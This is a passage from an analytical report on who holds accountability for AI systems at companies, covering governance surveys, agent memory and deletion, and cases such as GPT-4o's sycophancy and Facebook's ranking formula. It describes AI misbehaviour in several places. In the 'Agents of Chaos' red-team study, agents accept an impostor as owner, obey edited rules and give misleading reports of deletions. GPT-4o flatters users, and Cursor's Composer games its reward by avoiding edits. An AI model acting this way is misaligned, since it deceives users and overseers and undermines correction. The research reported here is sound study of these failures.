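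Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the software, such as written guidelines, an audit or a complaints channel. If the same managers answered this question and the one about accountability, at least one in six said accountability was unclear even though their firm had such a measure. Guidelines were the most common measure, and a firm can publish guidelines on using a tool without deciding who may change it. The OECD says researchers have not yet established which measures work.

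### Agents without an owner

In algorithmic management, a company usually buys or builds one system for many workers. With AI agents, it can have many systems, because employees with no technical training can now build their own. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners who govern AI in large organisations, and a survey of 370 executives. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and they recommend products of that kind. The interviews help explain how control gets lost, but ten are too few to show how often it happens.

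According to the practitioners, some companies have thousands of agents and no complete list of them. An agent usually runs with its creator's access rights. Suppose a nurse who is allowed to read patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. When the colleague asks the agent a question, it looks up the records using the nurse's access rights and gives the colleague the answer, though nobody decided to allow this. The nurse has changed who can use the organisation's memory, probably without realising it, and the person formally in charge of the records may never find out.

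Agents can also connect to other agents, including those of outside companies, and those may connect to others that the first company knows nothing about. One practitioner asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Switching off one agent does not necessarily stop work it has already passed on, and it cannot restore a database the agent has deleted. Practitioners also worried that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no owner to stop them. These were fears, and Elsayed and Jones do not report a case in which they came true.

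Almost all the practitioners wanted to begin with a register of agents, showing what each one does, who owns it and whether it is still running. They also wanted a short document for each agent that lists its permissions and the tools it can use. These records would help a security team find an agent quickly. But an owner's name is of little use if that person has left the company or lacks the access to switch the agent off, so a firm would have to check that each listed owner still works there and has that access.

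About 80% of the executives surveyed rated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones also report that 40% rated human oversight of important decisions as highly critical, but this figure leaves out those who rated it critical, so it does not show that executives cared less about oversight. These three figures do not show which of these controls the executives' companies had in place.

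Workers disagree about who should answer for an agent. In a survey reported by Startups Magazine, 20% named the person using it, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. The low figure for creators is surprising, because a creator's permissions often determine how much damage an agent can do. The article also reports that 26% of organisations let employees create agents without a manager's approval and only 9% review the agents employees create. Workers may not know their employer's rules, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the practitioners' explanation of how access spreads.

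### Who is supposed to be in charge

Surveys of executives also find disagreement about who holds formal responsibility. The Conference Board, a business research organisation with corporate members, surveyed 775 leaders and interviewed 20. Ownership of decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear, said 37% (Sugue, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, 2026). Managers in a Wharton business school study also found it unclear who should be responsible when AI fails (Bramwell, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, 2026).

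Board members are more confident than executives that responsibility for AI is clear. Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 executives and board members in the spring of 2026. In that survey, 90% of the board members said that responsibility for leading AI lay with the C-suite (a company's most senior executives) and their direct reports (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*). In a later Pearl Meyer survey, 53% of board members said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI, but only 34% of C-suite executives agreed, the lowest share of any group (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*).

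The first of these surveys was small, especially within each group. The gap in the second is large enough to take seriously, but it does not prove that the boards were mistaken. Board members may be thinking of the executive they would question after a failure, while executives may be thinking of who can approve a particular purchase or change. If so, the board knows whom to question, but it is unclear who makes the decisions, and the executive being questioned might have to ask several colleagues what happened.

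IBM paid for a much larger survey, of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy in response. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it benefits if executives think their current arrangements are inadequate. An unchanged policy may also mean that the old one worked. The survey suggests that news of incidents often reaches senior people, which is the part of accountability that a reporting line can provide, but it doesn't show whether they asked good questions.

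BSI's *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026) describes responsibility shifting from IT and strategy departments to boards and executives, along with rapid growth in advertisements for chief AI officers. BSI, the British standards and certification company, has a commercial interest in the subject. An advertisement shows that a company wants somebody with that title, but it is weak evidence that the new officer will be able to alter a reward function or stop a system.

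In most of the organisations that the audit and certification firm Schellman surveyed, the executive who decides whether to adopt an AI tool also answers for its failures. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) calls this "a single point of failure", because that executive has a reason to underrate the risks of their own decision. Schellman has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells independent assessments, the obvious remedy. The point about incentives is still sound, but addressing it does not require dividing the accountability. One executive can answer for the decision while somebody else assesses the risk, as on a RACI chart.

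Separating power from accountability would leave people answerable for systems they don't control. Some chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's technology, are already in this position, and they often take the blame for mistakes by models that an outside vendor built and runs. An adviser quoted by CIO Dive says that a vendor who cannot show what its model is doing is asking the CIO to "sign away accountability without giving you the tools to keep it". He advises CIOs to press vendors harder and to settle who is accountable before anything goes wrong. A large customer may get such terms more easily than a small one.

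### How quickly a firm could stop a system

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, surveyed over 3,400 professionals. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought longer.

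The 56% is a share of individuals working in ISACA's field, not of a random sample of companies, so it does not measure how many organisations would be slow to stop a system. A privacy specialist may not know how long a shutdown takes, while an engineer in the same organisation does. But the respondents include auditors and security staff, who might be the first to see that something is wrong, and if they do not know how to stop a system, they will lose time finding someone who does. Among those who gave an estimate, about four in five said an hour or less, though many of these estimates are probably untested. In another survey, reported in Accounting Today's *Lack of governance coordination on AI costing companies*, nearly three in four organisations were piloting, expanding or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a plan for when it goes wrong.

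Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the system. Northmoor's ticket agent does its damage over weeks, so an hour's delay would hardly matter once someone had decided to act, but an agent that is deleting files could finish in seconds. A more useful measure is how much harm a system can do between the first warning and the halt, which depends on its speed and permissions as well as on the staff.

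ISACA also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. Respondents most often named the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). Another 20% did not know. Only 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to its leaders or a regulator, so some boards may be responsible for systems that nobody in the company can explain to them.

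In ISACA's poll, only 36% of respondents said that people approved most of the AI's actions in advance. Another 26% said that people reviewed a selection afterwards, 11% said that people stepped in only after an alert, and 20% did not know what their organisation did. Reviewing actions afterwards can be sensible if they are harmless or reversible. It does not help with an action that staff cannot undo, unless somebody has limited the agent's permissions beforehand.

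### The named owner and the person who can act

The survey and field study findings differ partly because the researchers ask different questions. Survey researchers usually ask for the name or rank of the person in charge, which a respondent can truthfully take from an organisation chart. Field researchers follow a decision, such as a penalty for a late delivery, and ask who could have reversed it. The named owner is often not the person who can change the system. Economists distinguish the formal authority shown on the chart from the real authority that field researchers look for.

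At Northmoor, a survey would probably record Dunne as the clear owner of the ticket agent, but a customer who wanted it to stop stalling would have more success asking Wolski or Larkfield. A board would learn more by asking questions whose answers it can check in a log: who last changed the reward, whether that person could change it again before the next weekly training, and who could stop that training from going ahead.

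Field studies are biased in the other direction, because researchers who talk mainly to workers learn mostly what workers can see. Amazon's head office may revise a rate after local managers complain, and the workers would know only that the rate had changed. Meng and colleagues interviewed couriers and customers, and Xiao and colleagues reached the agencies but not the video platform's engineers. To find out where a complaint stops, a researcher would have to follow one from the worker who makes it to the person who can edit the formula, and interview everyone who handles it.

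## Tests and disputes over what a system remembers

Anyone who traces a complaint back to the rule behind it needs records, and those records are part of the system's memory. A deployed system can keep what it has learned in at least five places:

- The working context is the text a model can read while it writes an answer, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents.
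- Stored notes are short statements that an agent saves for later sessions, such as "this customer prefers email".
- A searchable document store holds manuals, policies or past tickets. The software finds relevant passages and copies them into the working context.
- Activity logs record what the system did and when.
- Trained weights contain what the model absorbed in training, spread across billions of numbers.

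Only the weights require training. As AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, points out, people say that an agent "learns" when it is only adding to its memory and the underlying model stays the same. The following arrangements are typical, though a contract or a setting can change any of them:

| Place | Who can read and export it | Who can write or correct it | How deletion works |
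|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The user, for the visible part; the firm running the service | Anyone whose message or document enters it; a correction sits next to the old text | It ends with the session, but logs may keep a copy |
| Stored notes | Whoever administers the agent | The agent, its administrators and sometimes ordinary users, through conversation | An administrator removes the note; later summaries may repeat it |
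| Document store | Staff with permission, and agents acting for them | Staff who maintain the documents | The firm removes the document and its entry in the search index |
| Activity logs | The vendor, and the client if the contract allows it | The software writes them; ideally nobody can alter them | They expire after a set period, unless a court orders otherwise |
| Trained weights | Usually only the developer | The developer, through training | The developer has to retrain or adjust the model |

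Deleting a fact from a model's weights is hard because no single number contains it. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, engineers may be unable to inspect or remove one fact directly. They can remove the example containing the fact from the training data and retrain the model, which is expensive. They can also adjust the existing weights, but they have to check that the fact is gone and that nothing else has changed. A filter that stops the model from mentioning the fact is cheaper, but it leaves the fact in the weights.

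Deletion is also unreliable in memory outside the weights. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants shared by many people in fictional hospitals, offices, schools and households. It used 2,218 questions to check whether the assistants helped people entitled to an answer, withheld information from those who were not, and forgot what users had asked them to delete. The overall score multiplies the three success rates, so an assistant that succeeds in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases scores about 50%. No method did well on all three. The best scores often came from giving the model the whole history every time, which is costly. The test did not check whether deleted information was still in a database or a backup, so even a perfect score for forgetting would show only that people could not get the information back by asking.

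### A wrong lesson at Northmoor

Suppose a fault in Northmoor's payment system blocks every refund above £50 from 10 to 17 March. The agent offers account credit instead, some customers accept, and the agent stores a note: "Refunds above £50 are not available; offer credit." Engineers repair the fault, but nobody corrects the note. On 16 June, Siddiqui, the risk officer, finds that the agent is still offering credit. If 40 customers a week ask for a refund of that size, the note has affected 520 customers in the 13 weeks since the repair. The problem did not show up in the closure figures, because a ticket counts as closed when the customer accepts credit.

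Wolski, the engineer, can delete the note in a minute, but the agent may write it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this can happen. A faulty rule shapes what an agent does, so its records come to contain many examples of that behaviour. If the agent then draws lessons from its records, it infers the same rule again. At Northmoor, those records include three months of tickets in which the agent offered credit.

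Wang and colleagues tested agents on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. In one comparison, agents either saved the advice they had drawn from past tasks or discarded it after one use, while keeping the records of the tasks themselves. Discarding the advice worked better in all four combinations of model and task. It raised success at household chores from 26.7% to 54.7% with one model, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% with another. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from errors that reappeared, because saved advice can also be unhelpful for other reasons. Wang and colleagues report only statistical associations for the reappearance itself.

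An error in memory is also hard to find by examining answers. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a small test, using 20 scenes and one model, in which researchers planted errors in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted entries were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the researchers asked the model to find the fault, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. When they gave it feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answer-writing step, because the record appeared to support the answer. Someone checking the Northmoor agent's offers of credit against its notes would likewise find that they match.

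Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, distinguished two ways a wrong answer can affect later ones. The system may save it, or the user may assume it is true when asking the next question. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the line of questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The experiments used small models and 144 constructed conversations, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial agent. The researchers also found that an error could remain in memory after it had disappeared from ordinary answers. A week without offers of credit would therefore not prove that Northmoor's agent had lost the rule.

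Wolski could keep the note and mark it as withdrawn, which would preserve the evidence, but the agent would then depend on the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, left the stored content alone and changed only the information about whether it was current, replaced or deleted. On one benchmark, the share of correct answers fell by about 41 percentage points, and it recovered when they restored that information. They caused the faults and selected the cases, so the result does not show how often labels fail in practice. It is still a reason to move a withdrawn note out of the agent's reach and keep a copy for investigators.

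Better records would have made the note easier to challenge, because a traceable source would have shown that it rested on one week of failed payments. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that every entry have an authorised writer and a source that an auditor can trace, even after the system has summarised or merged the entry. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a journal that records each decision with its inputs, the policy that applied and any human approval. They illustrate it with a customer-service email agent but did not deploy one.

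### "Agents of Chaos"

Northmoor's agent learned its wrong lesson from its own work, but people can also change what an agent remembers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited researchers to try to break them. Twenty took part over two weeks.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messages and memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run commands on its own virtual computer, and the agents communicated by email and the chat service Discord. Their memory was a file of long-term notes, a set of daily logs and a tool for searching both. An agent could edit all of these files and its own operating instructions. In the study, an agent's owner is the person who set it up and controlled its permissions, the provider is the company behind its model, and a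 non-owner is anyone else.

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners if the requests did not look harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another withheld a Social Security number in one exchange and disclosed it in a later one. Several failures concerned memory:

- Two agents kept growing files about a non-owner at her request, without telling their owner that these were using up storage.
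- One agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.
- One agent adopted a set of rules that a non-owner could still edit. After the non-owner changed them, the agent removed people from the chat server, and it also shared the rules with another agent.

Agents also gave misleading reports of what they had deleted. One said it had removed a secret, but it had only destroyed its own connection to the mailbox. Its owner could still see the email containing the secret in the mailbox held by the email provider. The agent later removed some researchers' names from its memory files and told one of them that "the record is gone", but the names were still in its working context.

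The agents refused some requests, including one to forge the sender of an email and one to alter stored emails directly. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures in early software with very broad permissions, and they say they did not try to measure how often these failures occur. A company could give its agents far less access. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, and that an owner may not know who has been writing to an agent's memory.

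Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when the agent disabled its owner's email to protect a non-owner's secret. They consider the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers over the computer, and the company that trained the model. The answer may differ between psychology, philosophy and law. Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

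Several people contributed to the outcome in the email case, and their contributions are fairly clear. The agent described the step as drastic and asked for confirmation, the researcher approved it again, and the owner had left the agent able to take it. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and a board could deal with it by judging each person's part, as Bovens prefers. But the board would need evidence that the agent had no way to alter. Agents were only supposed to add to OpenClaw's daily logs, but they could also edit them, and an agent that accepts an impostor may also record the wrong person as the source of an instruction. A firm therefore needs a log that its agents cannot alter and a reliable way to establish who gave each order.

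### Three meanings of ownership

A vendor may promise that clients "own" their data, but "own" can mean three things: having legal rights to use the data and to demand a copy, a correction or erasure; being able in practice to read, change or delete it; or having a duty to explain errors and put them right.

Legal rights over stored data, access to it and responsibility for decisions often belong to different parties. Northmoor's customers have legal rights over their personal data, but they cannot open the agent's notes. Larkfield, the vendor, can open all the conversations, but that does not entitle it to use them for other clients. Northmoor has to answer to a customer for a wrongly refused refund even if only Larkfield can retrieve the conversation.

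The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides much of the accountability for personal data between two roles. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. The controller must be able to show that the processing is lawful, and people normally send it their requests for access, correction or erasure. A processor has its own duties too, such as keeping the data secure.

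Because an AI agent is a means that an organisation uses, it is neither a controller nor a processor, and the organisation cannot hand its duty to the agent. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that detects a business trip in an employee's calendar and books the travel. The legal analysis starts from the same point whether the firm uses the agent, an office assistant or an outside travel agency acting as its processor.

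Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the roles are harder to assign when the agent is another company's service or calls on other services. The controller has to document where the data go. A blog post by Cyberwerksuite adds that the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls them, and that when an agent starts using a new tool, it may send data to a company with which the controller has no agreement.

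Northmoor is the controller when its agent answers customers, and Larkfield is its processor as long as it stores and uses the conversations on Northmoor's instructions. If Larkfield decides to use the same conversations to improve a product for other clients, it is probably also a controller for that purpose and has to justify that use.

Data protection law doesn't cover everything in the memory. A record that a named customer accepted £60 in credit is personal data. The note "Refunds above £50 are not available" identifies nobody, so a customer could not have it changed under the right to correct personal data. The duty to correct the note has to come from consumer law, the contract between Northmoor and Larkfield, or Northmoor's own decision about who is responsible for the agent's rules.

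### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also take control over a memory. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train language models. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence that users were infringing copyright with ChatGPT, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

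OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. The law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order. District judge Sidney Stein later rejected OpenAI's objections too. Dataconomy reports that he pointed to OpenAI's terms of service, which allowed the company to keep data to meet legal requirements.

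The effect on a business depended on which product it had bought. According to OpenAI, the order and its usual retention terms worked as follows:

| Product | Did the order apply? | Who normally controls how long content stays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | The individual user |
| ChatGPT Team | Yes | Each user |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | The organisation's administrators |
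| API (access for a customer's own software), ordinary terms | Yes | The customer, for content its application needs; OpenAI removes its logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | No | Nobody, because OpenAI stores no prompts or answers |

OpenAI could therefore be keeping chats that staff had deleted at companies with no part in the lawsuit. A small firm on the Team plan had less protection than a large one on Enterprise. If the small firm had promised its customers that it would erase their data within 30 days, it could no longer ensure this, but it might still be accountable to them for the promise.

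OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations, wherever the requests came from. In its October update, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the saved data and that it was not sharing it with the newspaper or the court at that time.

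After the order ended, OpenAI was still not free to delete everything else, because the agreement kept the parties' obligations under a federal rule that lets a court act against a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved. Any firm that expects a lawsuit over its agent faces a similar choice, since the logs that could embarrass it may also be the only evidence of who changed what. Vendors and clients would do better to agree in advance who can suspend deletion and who must tell whom when a court demands it.

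### When staff, vendors or versions change

The same retention terms matter when an employee leaves. On the Team plan, departing employees can delete their work conversations, which OpenAI removes within 30 days. On Enterprise, administrators decide how long to keep conversations. The company has no control over conversations in employees' personal accounts. A firm that wants to know why an employee set up an agent as they did should therefore save the relevant records before closing the account. It should also review what the agent has stored, because notes that reflect the employee's habits will continue to affect the agent's work.

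Replacing a vendor is harder because not all five kinds of memory transfer easily. Northmoor could usually take its documents and notes as text. A new vendor might have to rebuild the search index, because the numbers that represent each passage often depend on the model that produced them. Northmoor could take the logs only if the contract gave it the right to export them. The weights would normally stay with Larkfield. The AEPD warns that even one provider's services may develop separately, with different terms, incompatible interfaces and discontinued products. A client may therefore have to move part of a system's memory before it has decided to leave the provider.

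The GDPR requires a contract with a processor to let the controller choose whether personal data is deleted or returned when the service ends. Larkfield could return the conversations and delete its copies but still have a model it trained on them. Whether that model contains personal data depends on what it retained and what somebody could extract from it. A client can avoid part of this problem by settling before signing how its data may be used. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, whereas Intercom trains on live data from Fin.

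Restoring an earlier version of a system raises a different problem, because a "version" often means only the model. If Larkfield brings back the weights from February, the agent still has the note about refunds in its stored notes and the offers of credit in its past tickets. If Wolski restores only the notes, the agent may still favour credit, because Larkfield has retrained it 13 times on tickets that closed when the customer accepted credit. Memory and training can reinforce each other in this way, and memory may have contributed to some of GPT-4o's flattery. Restoring everything to February would remove the rule but also lose three months of correct notes, such as new prices and faults that customers have reported.

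*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the original record of events alongside the working memory, so that engineers can use it to correct the agent's conclusions. At Northmoor, Wolski could rebuild the notes from the original conversations and leave out the lesson from the week of the fault. He would also need to keep the tickets that followed from that lesson out of the agent's examples, and Larkfield would need to keep them out of training.

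Larkfield's 90-day limit makes this difficult. By 16 June, Larkfield has deleted the conversations from before 18 March, including those from the week when the payment system failed. The agent still has the rule, but nobody can read the exchanges that produced it. Most of the conversations with the 520 affected customers still exist, but Larkfield will delete about 40 more each week. Northmoor may be able to identify the customers from its billing records, but those records will not show what the agent told them. Before Wolski corrects the note, Siddiqui should ask Larkfield to suspend deletion.

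## Case records: objectives and rewards that led firms the wrong way

Few firms publish records as detailed as those Siddiqui needs. But in five cases, company statements, leaked documents or court files help answer the questions a board would ask: who set the objective, who changed the reward, which measures looked good, who objected, who reversed course and who answered for the result. OpenAI and Cursor were training language models, Facebook was ranking posts, Zillow was pricing houses, and Klarna was automating customer service.

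### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

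OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The written objective was sound, so the fault that made the model sycophantic must lie somewhere between that document and the finished model.

OpenAI starts with a base model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answer scores highest when the signals disagree.

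The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

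| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Suppose two teams each propose a new signal with a weight of 15%, and both signals favour flattery to the same degree. The candid answer scores higher when each signal is tested separately, but the flattering answer scores higher if OpenAI adopts both. OpenAI does test many adjustments separately before combining them. The April update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but might have contributed to the flattery.

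OpenAI also checked the combined model before release. The results of its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared the results with those of the old one. The users seemed to like the new model.

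The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in a trial were likely even if they no longer tracked how helpful the answers were. The tests' other measures, such as how much people used the model and which of two answers they preferred, also depend on what users like at the time.

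Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their unease, but launched it because trial users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call".

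Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. But the testers' warning was vague and the test results were favourable, so a careful manager might have launched too. OpenAI's failure to include a sycophancy test in its launch process is harder to excuse, because people there had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

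The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Somebody clearly had the power to stop the system and used it quickly, but this did not help anyone who had asked the flattering version about a serious decision over the weekend.

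OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B tests look good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The new rules make testers' unease count for more, but they do not specify whose unease is enough to block a launch, or who decides when testers and managers disagree.

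OpenAI's account names no decision-maker and uses "we" for the people who chose the weights, those who heard the testers' concerns and those who approved the launch. Willison compares it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. Engineers often leave names out of such reports so that colleagues will admit their mistakes. This is a reasonable way to find technical faults, but it is open to Thompson's complaint about the 9/11 Commission. An outsider cannot tell whether the person who approved the launch knew about the testers' concerns, or whether the person who chose the weights had any say in the launch.

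### Cursor's live training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Cursor's five-hour cycle for its coding model, Composer, allows more than 30 releases a week. At that pace, experienced testers could not spend much time with each version, so requiring someone to explicitly approve the behaviour of every release would be impractical. Managers have to approve the reward function and the automatic tests instead, and then watch what happens.

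Cursor's reward for Composer went wrong twice, when the model learned to issue invalid commands and when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The second problem was harder to fix because the engineers wanted the model to ask questions when a request was ambiguous. If a good edit scored 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model would do best by asking whenever an edit had less than an even chance of success, even if the request was clear. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the actual reward meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, so the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply.

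Cursor's headline figures might not have revealed this problem, because if the model makes only high-confidence edits, a larger share of its edits will stay in users' code. The team also needed to count the edits to see that the model was making fewer of them.

Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can exploit each step between collecting data and calculating the reward. They also try to train each version of the model on data that the same version produced, partly because training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

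Four engineers signed Cursor's account, while OpenAI's is credited only to the company. But the engineers were writing about a technique that improves their employer's product, and they could describe only the tricks they had detected.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Much of the reward would then come from how a client's own programmers react to the model's code. If those programmers tend to accept code without reading it, the model could learn to write code that looks right at a glance, although nobody at the client chose that reward.

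### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

OpenAI and Cursor corrected their rewards once they understood the problem, but Facebook kept much of a disputed formula for years after its staff reported the formula's effects.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product managers' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that watching content passively was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

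The company expressed the goal as a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and ranked posts in the News Feed to encourage as many of these interactions as possible. An internal system gave the following points:

| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared without text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment, message or reshare, or confirmed attendance at an event | 30 |

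Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes (Merril and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). It reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so suggested a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021). One employee warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

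KVIA reports that Facebook had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what they found meaningful, and that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports making a comment worth 30 likes. The results were consistent with the survey. According to an internal memo, users got more meaning from what close connections shared, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from emphasising comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

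In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Baker's terms, the metric gave quarrels the same weight as conversations, although Facebook's stated aim was to value only conversations. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, but a team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

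The figures that executives watched looked better in tests in August 2018. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But many users surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. In a presentation dated 6 May 2018, which Gizmodo later published, an employee had asked, "Is Ranking Good?"

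Political parties also complained about Facebook's algorithm. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one party's social media team in Poland estimated its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, and that the team blamed the algorithm. A party that attacks its opponents has a reason to blame somebody else, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

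Employees proposed several repairs, including reducing a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on far down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook adopted it for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing the extension, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for healthier interaction, and by 2020 Zuckerberg was using it to decide whether to adopt a change meant to make interaction healthier.

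Facebook did change other parts of the formula:

- It reduced the weight of the angry emoji in 2018, according to the Washington Examiner's *Language barriers and anger emojis*. It later cut the weight to zero with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, so at least one repair turned out to cost nothing.
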